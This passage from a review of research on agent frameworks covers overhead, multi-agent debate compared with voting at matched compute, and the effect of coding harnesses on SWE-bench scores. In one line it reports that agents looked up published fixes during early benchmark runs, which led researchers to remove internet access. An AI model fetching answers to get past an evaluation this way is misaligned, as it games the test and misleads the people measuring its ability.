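The recorded output of 83,196 tokens is harder to explain. It averages about one token for every eight requests, even though the solver was supposed to write out its reasoning. The costs per question are calculated from the recorded tokens, so they may be too low for every framework.

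### Overhead and control

Orogat and colleagues classify frameworks by what controls the order of steps. The developer controls it in LangGraph, and the agents control it in CrewAI. The classification also includes simulation-style frameworks, such as Concordia, in which every action goes through a shared environment that determines what happens next.

The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini "What is 2+2?" 50 times directly and 50 times through each framework. This is one of the few comparisons with a truly bare model, though it measures speed rather than accuracy. They also wrote a minimal simulation-style framework to test whether Concordia's overhead comes from the simulation-style design or from how its developers built it.

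| System | Median response time | Framework's own processing | Model calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 0.50 s | None | 1 | 30 |
| LangGraph | 0.55 s | 2 ms | 1 | 14 |
| CrewAI | 0.74 s | 17 ms | 1 | 168 |
| Agno | 0.90 s | 365 ms | 1 | 14 |
| AutoGen | 0.96 s | 6 ms | 1 | 26 |
| Minimal simulation | 0.52 s | 14 ms | 1 | 46 |
| Concordia | 30.6 s | 28.6 s | 3 | 3,150 |

AutoGen took almost twice as long as the bare model, but its own code accounted for only 6 milliseconds. The rest was spent waiting for the model, so ranking frameworks by total response time would be misleading. Concordia took 28.6 seconds even excluding time spent in the model, and it produced about 100,000 characters of output for a one-digit answer. The minimal version handled the same question in about half a second, so simulation-style frameworks do not have to be slow. Orogat and colleagues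 partly attribute Concordia's delay to its "game master" calling the model to interpret each action, but the 28.6 seconds exclude the model's time on those calls, so most of the delay must come from other parts of Concordia.

AutoGen also needed only one call here. This suggests that its runaway exchanges in the 22-framework study came from how the two agents were connected rather than from an unavoidable feature of the framework.

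The types differ on a larger task. Orogat and colleagues tested a planner and three specialists (flights, hotels and budget) on planning a four-day trip from Boston to New York for $500. LangGraph made four model calls and sent 138 input tokens. CrewAI made seven calls and sent 2,677, because each specialist needed a second call to read its tool's result. This was a single example, so the ratio may not hold for other tasks.

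LangGraph was cheap partly because the developer placed the search tool and calculator at fixed points in the graph, where they always run. In another version, GPT-4o-mini could choose whether to use the tool. It never called the tool and produced no valid plan when the instructions described the tool as optional, but it completed the task when they named the tool as the way to get prices. A graph can therefore guarantee an important step, such as an identity check before a refund, that an agent choosing its own steps might skip. A developer can do this in ordinary code too, but a graph-based framework makes it easy.

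### Roles, plans and memory

Role-based frameworks usually give each agent a job title, so it matters whether the title itself does anything. Orogat and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write machine-learning programs for five datasets and told it that it was a data scientist, a researcher, a data analyst or an engineer. The titles made almost no difference. On a dataset called Volkert, the programs scored 65.3 without a title and between 65.0 and 65.8 with one. (The score is F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100.)

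When the researchers instead gave the model an expert's step-by-step procedure, the score rose to about 95, again with or without a title. On a set of Yelp reviews, the score rose from 42 to between 96 and 100. A perfect score at predicting star ratings is suspicious, and some programs may have used a column that revealed the answer. That would weaken the evidence for expert procedures, but not the finding that titles have no effect. These results suggest that a team of named specialists is unlikely to help unless its members have different instructions, tools or information.

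CrewAI can also ask the model for a plan before it starts work. The plan must follow a set format, which weak models often got wrong. Qwen-7B made format errors on 85% of GSM8K problems, and its accuracy fell from 13.0% to 3.4%. Orogat and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy in models below the frontier to format errors. GPT-4.1 never broke the format, yet its accuracy still fell from 94.2% to 80.7% on GSM8K and from 86% to 60% on 100 harder mathematics problems.

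When GPT-4.1 wrote a plan in free form, it scored 78.2% on GSM8K and 84% on the harder problems. Planning itself may therefore have lowered the score on GSM8K, while something specific to CrewAI's method may have lowered it on the harder problems. The newest models lost at most about three points under CrewAI's planning but took 2.5 to 15 times as long.

Memory settings can matter more than the choice of framework. On a memory benchmark with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the OpenAI Agents SDK scored 6.1% when it kept very little recent history and 20.6% when it kept the most. LangGraph and CrewAI, which both retrieve relevant passages from a store instead of replaying the history, scored 23.8% and 13.5%. Most of these figures come from single runs. The researchers repeated only the mathematics test, five times on four models, and its accuracy varied by up to 4.1 points. The largest differences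 well exceed that, but the smaller ones may be due to chance.

### Eighteen architectures on business workflows

Grade-school problems and sums test little of what companies use agents for. *AgentArch* (Bogavelli, Subramani and Sharma, 2025) tested 18 architectures on two business workflows at the software company ServiceNow. The simpler workflow uses eight tools to decide whether an employee can take time off. The harder one uses 31 tools to handle or escalate customer requests. Each workflow has 60 requests, and the researchers ran every request eight times. An attempt succeeds only if the system calls the required tools, gives them the right inputs and reaches the right decision.

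The researchers wrote the architectures themselves instead of using commercial frameworks. They compared a single agent with two kinds of team, one in which specialists could communicate only through an orchestrator and one in which they could also contact each other. They also varied how much earlier work the agents could see, whether the agents had "thinking tools", and whether they chose actions through function calling or ReAct. With function calling, the model uses its built-in format for requesting a tool, while with ReAct it writes out its reasoning and then the action. Even the single agent had all the tools, so the study did not test a bare model.

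No architecture was best for every model. The highest success rates came from single agents with function calling, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reaching 70.8% on the time-off task and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reaching 35.3% on the customer-request task. GPT-4.1-mini scored 67.1% on time off in a team with an orchestrator, but as little as 4.6% with another architecture. OpenAI's o3-mini did best on time off as a single agent, with 56.7%, but on customer requests it scored 22.3% with an orchestrator and about 2% alone.

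These differences are much larger than those between the thirteen similar frameworks in the 22-framework study, because Bogavelli and colleagues changed what the agents did and saw, not just the library that ran them. The choice between the two kinds of team had little effect, but ReAct hurt results much more when several agents used it. With multi-agent ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4 requested nonexistent tools or agents in about 36% of attempts, compared with none under any other arrangement.

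The thinking tools produced one of the largest improvements. They only return whatever the model writes into them, which gives the model room to work out dates or summarise what it has found. With them, GPT-4.1's score as a single agent rose from 48.5% to 70.8% on time-off tasks. They had little effect on customer requests, which involve less calculation.

The better design also depends on what counts as success. On customer requests, a team of GPT-4.1 agents using function calling reached the right final decision in 97% to 99% of attempts, compared with 79% to 86% for a single agent. But a single agent achieved GPT-4.1's best score for the whole procedure, and more often chose the right tools and inputs. A company that only needs requests to reach the right department might prefer the team, while one that must also record each step correctly might prefer the single agent. Bogavelli and colleagues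 did not measure cost, which could change either choice.

The best system's reported 6.34% chance of succeeding on all eight attempts (pass^8) appears to be its 70.8% success rate raised to the eighth power, which is accurate only if every request is equally hard. The real pass^8 is probably higher, as it was for GPT-4o on τ-bench.

### Missing tools

A framework can also fail because it lacks a tool the task needs. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared seven frameworks running DeepSeek-V3.1, each with its default tools. One test was to fix the 300 software issues in SWE-bench Lite. The last column of the table shows the total cost divided by the number of issues fixed.

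| Framework | Type | Issues fixed | Total cost | Cost per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentOrchestra | Multi-agent | 10 (3%) | $64.05 | $6.41 |
| GPTswarm | Single-agent | 15 (5%) | $2.13 | $0.14 |
| OWL | Multi-agent | 31 (10%) | $2.49 | $0.08 |
| OpenHands | Single-agent | 146 (49%) | $54.48 | $0.37 |
| Trae | Single-agent | 154 (51%) | $15.53 | $0.10 |
| SWE-agent | Single-agent | 159 (53%) | $42.16 | $0.27 |
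| SE-Agent, three rounds | Single-agent | 161 (54%) | $106.91 | $0.66 |

Both multi-agent frameworks did badly. Yin and colleagues found that AgentOrchestra, OWL and GPTswarm all lacked tools for producing a patch in the required format, so many of their patches were invalid. The four frameworks that did well are all single-agent systems, so the table has no results for a team with the right tools. These four differ by only 15 issues out of 300, but their costs varied far more. Trae fixed almost as many issues as SE-Agent at about a seventh of the cost.

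The ranking changed when the task did not require a patch. GPTswarm correctly identified about 78% of the flaws in 115 smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), the best result of the seven frameworks. SWE-agent identified 76%.

SE-Agent is the clearest example of a design that helps with one task and hurts with another. It works in rounds, and each round after the first builds on a review of earlier attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, the share of issues fixed rose from 47% after the first round to 54% after the third. When the task was to write a new program from a description, a combined quality score fell from 0.46 to 0.15 over the three rounds, mainly because far fewer of the programs ran.

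## Does the gain survive when the single model gets the same compute?

SE-Agent fixed more software issues after three rounds than after one, but each round was also another attempt, and a plain agent given three attempts might have improved too. Debates between agents have the same problem. If five agents each answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again, they make ten model calls. When such a debate beats a single call, the gain may come from the discussion or just from the extra calls.

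Self-consistency, a vote among one model's independent answers, can help show whether a gain comes from the framework or from the extra compute. It improves accuracy when the right answer is the one the model gives most often. For example, if a model is right on 60% of its attempts at a yes-or-no question, a vote among five independent attempts is right 68% of the time. Each vote is a bare model call, and counting the votes takes a few lines of code, so this baseline is very close to the bare model but uses more compute.

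### How PACE compares budgets

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation (PACE), which records six resources for each system: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools or checkers. Two different designs will rarely match on all six, so before seeing the results, researchers have to choose which ones to match.

PACE sorts baselines into four categories. Category A is a single greedy pass. Category B combines several independent samples, usually by vote, without checking that the other resources are equal. Category C gives both systems the same limit on a named resource, as Tran and Kiela did with thinking tokens. Category D measures the single model at many budgets and compares the multi-agent system with the resulting curve.

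PACE rules out a gain from communication if a baseline does at least as well as the multi-agent system while using no more of the chosen resources. To show a gain, the multi-agent system must beat a baseline that used at least as much. If a debate uses 10,000 tokens and beats a vote that used 3,000, the question stays open, because a larger vote might have won. Even if the debate beats a larger vote, another way of using the same resources on one model might do better.

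### Splitting a gain in two

The difference between a multi-agent system and a single pass has two parts:

multi-agent − single pass = (multi-agent − best single model at the same budget) + (best single model at the same budget − single pass)

The first bracket is the coordination effect and the second is the compute effect. Nobody can measure the best possible single-model result, so in practice a vote stands in for it. If the vote used no more resources than the multi-agent system, the true coordination effect is no higher than the estimate.

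In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B, on seven benchmarks that included arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic and common sense. The copies answered separately, then went through two rounds of reading one another's answers and revising their own. A vote on the revised answers decided the debate's result.

Averaged over both models and all seven benchmarks, a single run scored 67.0% and the debate scored 71.5%, a gain of 4.5 points. But a vote on the debate's five original answers, before any discussion, scored 74.7%. The extra compute therefore added 7.6 points, and the coordination removed 3.1 (calculated before rounding). The vote needed only a third of the debate's calls.

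Nearly all of the 3.1-point deficit comes from arithmetic and school mathematics. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 99% with voting and 76% with debate. On the other five benchmarks, debate and voting were level on average. These results are therefore better evidence that discussion adds nothing than that it does harm.

Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 94.3% on GSM8K by voting and 94.0% after debate. But in one test, where the agents had different personas, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on medical questions and voting scored 82.4%.

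### How many votes a debate should face

A five-answer vote is enough to rule out a gain, but crediting one requires a larger vote. If token use is the resource to match, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the number of votes that would cost as much as a debate:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

K is the number of agents and T is the number of rounds, including the first, in which each agent answers alone. A single sample consists of a prompt and an answer, and r is the answer's share of its tokens, so r is 0.5 when the two are equally long.

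KT is the number of model calls. The rest is the extra reading, because in every round after the first, each of the K agents reads K − 1 messages. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the calls use as much compute as ten samples, and the reading uses the same amount again. A debate of this size should therefore be compared with a vote over about 20 samples from the single model.

The agents in the experiment by Choi and colleagues answered three times, so T is 3 in this formula. (They call it a two-round debate because they don't count the first answers.) At r = 0.5, that debate would use as much compute as 35 votes, but it did worse on average than five votes.

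The formula assumes that agents read only the latest messages. If they reread the whole discussion each time, token use grows with the square of the number of rounds. The formula also counts a token the model reads as equal to one it writes, although providers usually charge less for reading. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), debates with three agents and three rounds generated only 6% more tokens than nine separate answers, but used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

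Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 small models. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA. Compared with a vote of nine samples, debate showed no detectable difference on GSM8K or MMLU and scored 2.3 points lower on CommonsenseQA.

A modified debate did better in *Remember and Reweight* (2026). Its agents have a memory of past experience and estimates of confidence, and on three models their average accuracy was higher than that of a vote of nine samples. Both methods made nine calls, but by the formula above, a debate of this size uses as much compute as 15 samples when r is 0.5. The result is a promising counterexample, but the vote's accuracy was still rising as the number of samples went from three to six to nine, so a vote with equal tokens might have closed the gap. A test of a single model with the same memory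 would also be useful.

### What the audit of nine studies found

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these rules to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies. The table gives the multi-agent systems' average accuracy minus the baseline's. Many configurations appear in more than one row.

| Category | Baseline | Comparisons | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Single greedy pass | 358 | −3.2 points |
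| B | Several independent samples | 360 | −5.1 points |
| C | Same limit on a named resource | 114 | −1.2 points |
| D | Curve of accuracy against cost | 2 | +2.0 points |

Multi-agent systems lost on average even to a single pass, but much of that loss comes from one study, by Zhang and colleagues, which supplied 180 of the configurations. Without it, the average loss is only 0.5 points. In that study, the AgentVerse framework running on Llama 3.1 8B scored between 5% and 25% on six benchmarks where the same model scored between 40% and 86% by itself. A gap that large suggests the framework wasn't working properly with such a small model.

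The rows also cover different studies, so differences between rows could come from the studies rather than the baselines. Five studies report both a single pass and a sampled baseline for the same systems. In these, sampling raised the single model's score by 3.6 points on average. Switching to the sampled baseline eliminated 53 of the 123 apparent wins, but only 15 of those 53 had been clearly larger than chance variation against the single pass.

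The audit ruled out a gain for 356 of the 516 configurations (69%) and left 109 undecided. The other 51 beat a baseline that had an equal limit or a higher cost, but 16 of those come from the 100-token budget that Tran and Kiela discount.

The two comparisons in category D come from Wunderlich and colleagues, who ran Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. A vote of ten samples scored 68.7%, and debate scored 70.0%. Mixture-of-agents, in which some model calls read several independent answers and write a combined one, scored 71.4%. These comparisons are the audit's best evidence that communication between model calls helps, though the methods used only roughly equal compute.

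The gain was much larger on a benchmark called SMFR, where a multi-agent system designed by human experts scored 96.5% and a vote of five scored 57.0%. But the experts' system had specialised tools that the voters lacked, which shows why PACE counts tools as a resource. Automatically designed multi-agent systems scored between 20% and 63% on the same benchmark, so the tools probably mattered more than the conversation between agents.

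### A direct test with shared and split evidence

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran new experiments with Llama 3.1 8B. In the first, five copies of the model debated 250 MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds, and every copy saw the same question. In the second, the copies had to choose the best of four candidates in each of 200 invented problems, and each copy saw only part of the evidence.

| Method | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Tokens per question | Split-evidence accuracy | Tokens per problem |
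|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 40.8% | 1,172 | 92.5% (with all the evidence) | 777 |
| Vote | 58.1% (16 votes) | 13,982 | 1.0% (30 votes) | 23,002 |
| Debate | 56.7% | 19,571 | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Debate with unrelated messages | 55.0% | 19,144 | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 50.8% | 13,409 | Not tested | Not tested |

On MMLU-Pro, debate scored almost 16 points higher than a single call but 1.5 points lower than the vote. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between debate and the vote runs from 6.5 points lower to 3.5 points higher. Some of the gain over a single call has little to do with reasoning. About 16% of the single answers were unreadable, mostly because the model ran out of space, and were scored as wrong. Any method that makes several attempts can recover from such failures.

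In the debate with unrelated messages, each agent read messages about a different question, to test whether agents learn from what the others write. Accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, so the agents seem to have benefited mainly from extra attempts. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found something similar with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K. The model scored 25.6% in one pass and 58.8% with debate, but 61.0% when it corrected its own answers alone and 63.2% in a control condition that used noise instead of debate.

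Debate also made agreement a weaker sign that an answer was correct. On MMLU-Pro, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions after debating, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

The split-evidence problems were meant to give communication a better chance to help, since agents with the same evidence have no new information to share. Each candidate had scores on ten criteria. All five agents saw the same four, which favoured the wrong candidate, and each agent also saw two of the other six. On the six criteria that any one agent saw, the wrong candidate led by 6 points, but on all ten the right one won by 38 to 32.

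Debate beat a vote that used similar compute by 17 percentage points on these problems. The vote was easy to beat because the problems were built so that agents that don't communicate will choose the wrong candidate. Debate was right 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing (25%) and worse than debate with unrelated messages. A single call with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used about 3% as many tokens.

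One reason is that the agents often left out information only they had. Every agent mentioned all its private evidence in just 12 of the 200 problems, and even then debate succeeded only a third of the time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites a broader test by Li, Naito and Shirado, in which groups drawn from 15 models got 30.1% right when the information was divided among them, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all of it. These results favour keeping the evidence in one context when it fits. They are less informative about jobs too large for one context, which is where Anthropic uses subagents.

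### When discussion makes answers worse

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why debate adds so little. In their model, an agent spreads its belief over the possible answers and gives more weight to an answer each time another agent supports it. If agents start with 60% of their belief on the right answer, then on average 60% of the answers they read will be right. A particular discussion may move them towards the right answer or away from it, but their average belief in it stays at 60%. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed almost flat from round to round.

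The final vote can still get worse, because agents that copy one another start to make the same mistakes. In the yes-or-no example, five independent voters are right 68% of the time. If they copy one another at random until they all agree, they are right 60% of the time, the same as one agent. Choi and colleagues reduced this loss by having agents keep any answer that matched the majority. This raised Qwen's average from about 73% to 76%, slightly below the 76.9% it got by voting without debate.

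Real discussions may correct mistakes more often than they cause them, or the reverse. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes this with two probabilities. In each round, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of agents are right before the round, the share changes by

(1 − p)a − pb.

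A round of discussion lowers expected accuracy when the share of agents that are already right is above the conformity threshold, a/(a + b), where a is the chance that the round corrects a wrong agent and b is the chance that it misleads a right one. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, the threshold is two-thirds. When 50 of 100 agents are right, a round corrects ten and misleads five on average. When 80 are right, it corrects four and misleads eight. Discussion can therefore hurt a model that is usually right, even if it is more likely to correct a wrong agent than to mislead a right one, because there are fewer errors to correct.

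An outside check can raise the threshold. If a test suite accepts every change that produces a right answer but blocks 90% of changes that produce a wrong one, b falls to 0.01 and the threshold rises to about 95%. A fair comparison would let the single model use the same tests.

The threshold is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them. It assumes that a and b stay constant, but an agent is probably more likely to switch when four others disagree with it than when one does. Measuring a and b from a finished debate doesn't help much, because the calculated threshold will be above the agents' starting accuracy if and only if their accuracy rose. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the formula would reproduce the 45% threshold of Kim and colleagues if a were 0.82 times b, but the 0.82 was chosen to fit. A separate analysis of 235 configurations from four studies found no sign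 of a break at 45%.

Even a debate below its threshold may not be worth running. In the transcripts that Ferreira and colleagues examined, helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones in every case, yet debate did no better than nine votes. Voting also removes errors, so a debate has to remove more errors than voting does to be worth running.

A system could instead hold a debate only on the questions where it helps. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tested whether three initial votes can identify those questions. Debate was only slightly better than voting on average because many gains and losses cancelled out, so choosing the right questions every time would be valuable. The votes could identify where debate was safe but not where it was useful.

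### Work that cannot be put to a vote

The audit covers mostly question answering, and debate is its most common design. Coding and web browsing supply only 62 of the 474 comparisons in categories B and C, and 18 of those use just 20 tasks each. The audit therefore provides little evidence about long jobs in which agents keep separate files or contexts. None of the nine studies controlled for time, so it cannot show whether a team would finish sooner. The new experiments mainly used one small model, and a stronger one might make better use of other agents' messages.

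Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, which open-ended work rarely produces. Choi and colleagues could not take a vote when they tried debate on news summaries, so they compared the best agent before and after discussion. The score on a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary barely changed, from 27.6% to 28.3% after three rounds.

This comparison is easier to set up for code, because tests can choose among independent attempts, as they do among Agentless's candidate patches. For other open-ended work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends producing several independent drafts and using one more call to choose or combine them, using as many tokens in total as the multi-agent system. Because that last call reads the drafts, this baseline includes some communication. It can therefore show whether a longer exchange is worth having, but not whether communication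 helps at all. For Anthropic's research system, the equivalent test would be several separate runs of the single agent, with one call to merge their reports.

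## Does changing the harness matter more than running it again?

A framework may score higher than a single model by chance, even when both get the same compute. An agent can fail a task on one run and solve it on the next with nothing changed, so two equally good harnesses will rarely get the same score.

Published estimates of how much the harness matters conflict. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) first reported average scores from 52.4 to 76.2 for six harnesses running the same eight models, a spread of 23.8 points. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) initially found a spread of 27.4 points among five harnesses running one model. Other studies that also kept the model fixed found almost no difference between harnesses. All of these studies compare harnesses only with one another, not with a bare model.

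### The rerun as a yardstick

Liu and Han argue that nobody can interpret such figures without knowing how much a score changes when the same harness runs twice. They ran seven models in the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent and in two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode. They then repeated runs without changing anything, using all three harnesses for five of the models and only Claude Code for the other two.

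The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. The hard set is the 45 tasks that annotators expected to take a person more than an hour. The large set is 447 other tasks, 445 of which the tests could score. The agents had no internet access because many had looked up the published fixes in early runs. The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each run solved.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
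|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 19, 20 | 17, 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 21, 23 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

Each harness did best on two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the seventh. The harnesses' averages over all seven models differed by at most 1.5 points.

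On the hard tasks, rerunning the same harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes, and switching to another harness also changed 13%. Switching the model changed 26%. On the large set with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reruns changed 6% to 8% of outcomes, and harness switches changed 7% to 8%.

Equal flip rates do not prove that two harnesses are equally good, because a flip rate doesn't show which harness did better on the tasks that flipped. Suppose a run with each harness gives different results on six of the 45 tasks. The flip rate is 13% whether each harness passes three of the six, which makes their scores equal, or one harness passes all six, which puts it 13 points ahead.

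A better test is whether one harness outperforms another on the same tasks when they are run again. For the two Qwen models, Liu and Han found 12 cases in which exactly one of a pair of harnesses succeeded at a task in each of two runs. The same harness succeeded both times in five cases, and the successful harness changed in the other seven, about what chance would produce. When they compared the two models in the same way, the same model succeeded both times in 10 of 15 cases. These counts are small, and even 10 of 15 is compatible with chance.

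The agents also edited mostly the same files regardless of the harness. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of files, the similarity was 0.80 between two runs in the same harness, 0.79 between runs in different harnesses, and 0.74 between runs with different models.

Changes inside a harness had little effect either. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, then its command line, and then went back to a version a year older. Claude Opus 5 solved 34 to 37 of the hard tasks with these changes and 35 or 36 without them.

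### How small a difference a test can detect

Forty-five tasks are too few to show that two harnesses are equal. A paired comparison uses only the tasks on which two runs disagree, because a task that both solve or both fail doesn't show which is better. On the hard set, that leaves about six tasks. If the harnesses are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the chance that either harness wins all six is 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%, just below the usual 5% cut-off. With only five disagreements, winning all five would not be enough, because the chance of that is about 6%.

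Liu and Han calculate that a test on the 45 tasks in the hard set would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. Researchers usually want to detect a real effect 80% of the time, which a test on 45 tasks cannot do, however large the difference. A test on 445 tasks can do so for differences of about 5 points.

The large set therefore puts much tighter limits on how much the harness could matter. Four models ran on it, giving 12 differences between pairs of harnesses. For eight of these, the whole 90% confidence interval lies within 5 points of zero. Claude Code sends the most text with each step and mini-SWE-agent the least, yet their average scores were 0.2 points apart, with an interval from 0.9 points in mini-SWE-agent's favour to 1.2 in Claude Code's. For a single model, the true difference between harnesses could still be two or three points.

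Even on the large set, a single run can mislead about whether the harness matters. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measures this variation more thoroughly. The researchers ran three models in two harnesses, at two temperature settings each, ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even at a temperature of zero, because servers round and batch calculations differently from run to run.

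A small difference early in a run can decide its outcome. For example, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens in two runs on a bug in Django, a Python web framework. In one run it then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

Averaging repeated runs reduces this variation, but detecting a small difference between harnesses takes many runs. If the standard deviation between runs is σ points and the true difference is δ points, the standard formula gives about 15.7 × (σ/δ)² runs of each harness for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the study's median σ of 1.5, that is two runs of each harness for a 5-point difference, nine for a 2-point difference and 36 for a 1-point difference. More runs of the same tasks do not test whether the result would hold on different tasks.

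Results on individual tasks can also vary between runs even when the overall score barely changes. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five identical runs of the model GLM-5.1 on a coding benchmark. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

### Real effects in both directions

Some harness effects are too large or too consistent to dismiss as chance. On the large set with Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 70.1% of the tasks, compared with 78.2% for Claude Code and 79.3% for mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han attribute part of this gap to the limit on response length. OpenCode cut responses off at 32,000 tokens and did not prompt the model to continue. Thirty-four attempts ended this way, and 33 failed, nearly all without changing a file. Claude Code's limit interrupted the model in 52 attempts, but the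 harness prompted it to continue, and only one attempt ended at the limit.

Without the tasks on which a harness hit a limit, OpenCode's deficit falls from 8 or 9 points to between 3 and 5, so the limit seems to explain about half of it. Liu and Han also reran 73 affected tasks twice with a limit of 131,000 tokens. OpenCode succeeded in 99 of 146 attempts, up from 86 with the original limit, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. Adding Claude Code's instruction to continue made less difference, but most of those reruns never reached the limit, so the test was weak.

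DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved more hard tasks in OpenCode, with 27 in each run, than in mini-SWE-agent, with 21 and 20. That is a lead of 14 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. On the large set, its results in the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. Liu and Han do not identify a cause, and the lead is the largest of the 21 differences they measured on the hard set, so luck probably exaggerated it. The first version of their paper, which Dickson reported on in October 2026, covered five models and found only the loss. The gain appeared after they tested two more models.

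*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports an even larger effect. Mistral's Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks in nano-agent, a minimal harness that the researchers wrote, and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, which has more features. Both figures are averages of ten runs, so chance cannot explain the gap of nearly 29 points. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers trained it in R2E-Gym, scored 3 points higher there than in nano-agent.

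At zero temperature in R2E-Gym, Devstral-2 solved about 60% of tasks at least once in five attempts, close to the 63.8% it solved in a single attempt in nano-agent. The worse harness seems to have made the model less reliable rather than unable to solve the tasks.

A harness can also matter a lot when the context window is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of one harness with a window of 20,480 tokens. One kept the full conversation. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. The second solved 72 of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 43 for the first. It also helped three other models without retuning.

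Liu and Han's Qwen models had a context window about six times as large, and managing it made much less difference. In one run with Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of mini-SWE-agent's 45 attempts at the hard tasks overflowed the window. The other two harnesses shorten long conversations, but they solved only three of those 11 tasks, so the model would probably have failed most of them anyway.

### Why the lightest harness can use the most tokens

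For some models, the choice of harness affected cost much more than accuracy. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard set, Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much per attempt as OpenCode in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could easily be chance. But with Claude Opus 5.5 on the same tasks, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

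Liu and Han attribute the differences to three things. A harness sends a preamble, made up of its standing instructions and tool descriptions, with every call. It keeps some of what each step produces in the history. And the model takes more steps in some harnesses than in others. If the preamble has P tokens, each step adds g tokens to the history, and the run takes n steps, the total input is roughly

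nP + g × n(n − 1)/2.

Claude Code's preamble is about 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's is 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's is 800. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took an average of 104 steps in Claude Code, each adding about 1,300 tokens to the history, and 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent, each adding about 1,040. The formula gives roughly 8.7 million input tokens for Claude Code and 10.4 million for mini-SWE-agent. The smaller harness uses about 1.6 million fewer tokens on the preamble but about 3.3 million more on the history. The two cost almost the same because caching makes repeated text cheap.

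GLM-5.3-Flash took 88 steps in Claude Code and 80 in mini-SWE-agent, but Claude Code cost about twice as much, mostly because it used more text per step. Claude Code apparently also resends the model's earlier reasoning, which adds to the history.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. Each combination of model and harness attempted the same 50 command-line tasks once. The harnesses solved 48% to 50% of the tasks with Qwen and 38% to 46% with MiniMax. The largest difference, 8 points, has a 95% interval of zero to 18 points. The gap in token use was much wider, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

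That ratio is probably far too high. Vats and Golev took Goose's token counts from a different field than they used for the other two harnesses. Those counts come to about 550 to 750 tokens per turn, which is too few for a harness that resends its instructions and a growing history each time. The field may have recorded only the last call. In the current version of Harness-Bench, which counts cached input for every harness, OpenCode used between 0.8 and 3.7 times as many tokens per task as Goose, depending on the model. Vats and Golev counted tokens the same way for OpenCode and OpenHands, and those two differed by less than a factor of two.

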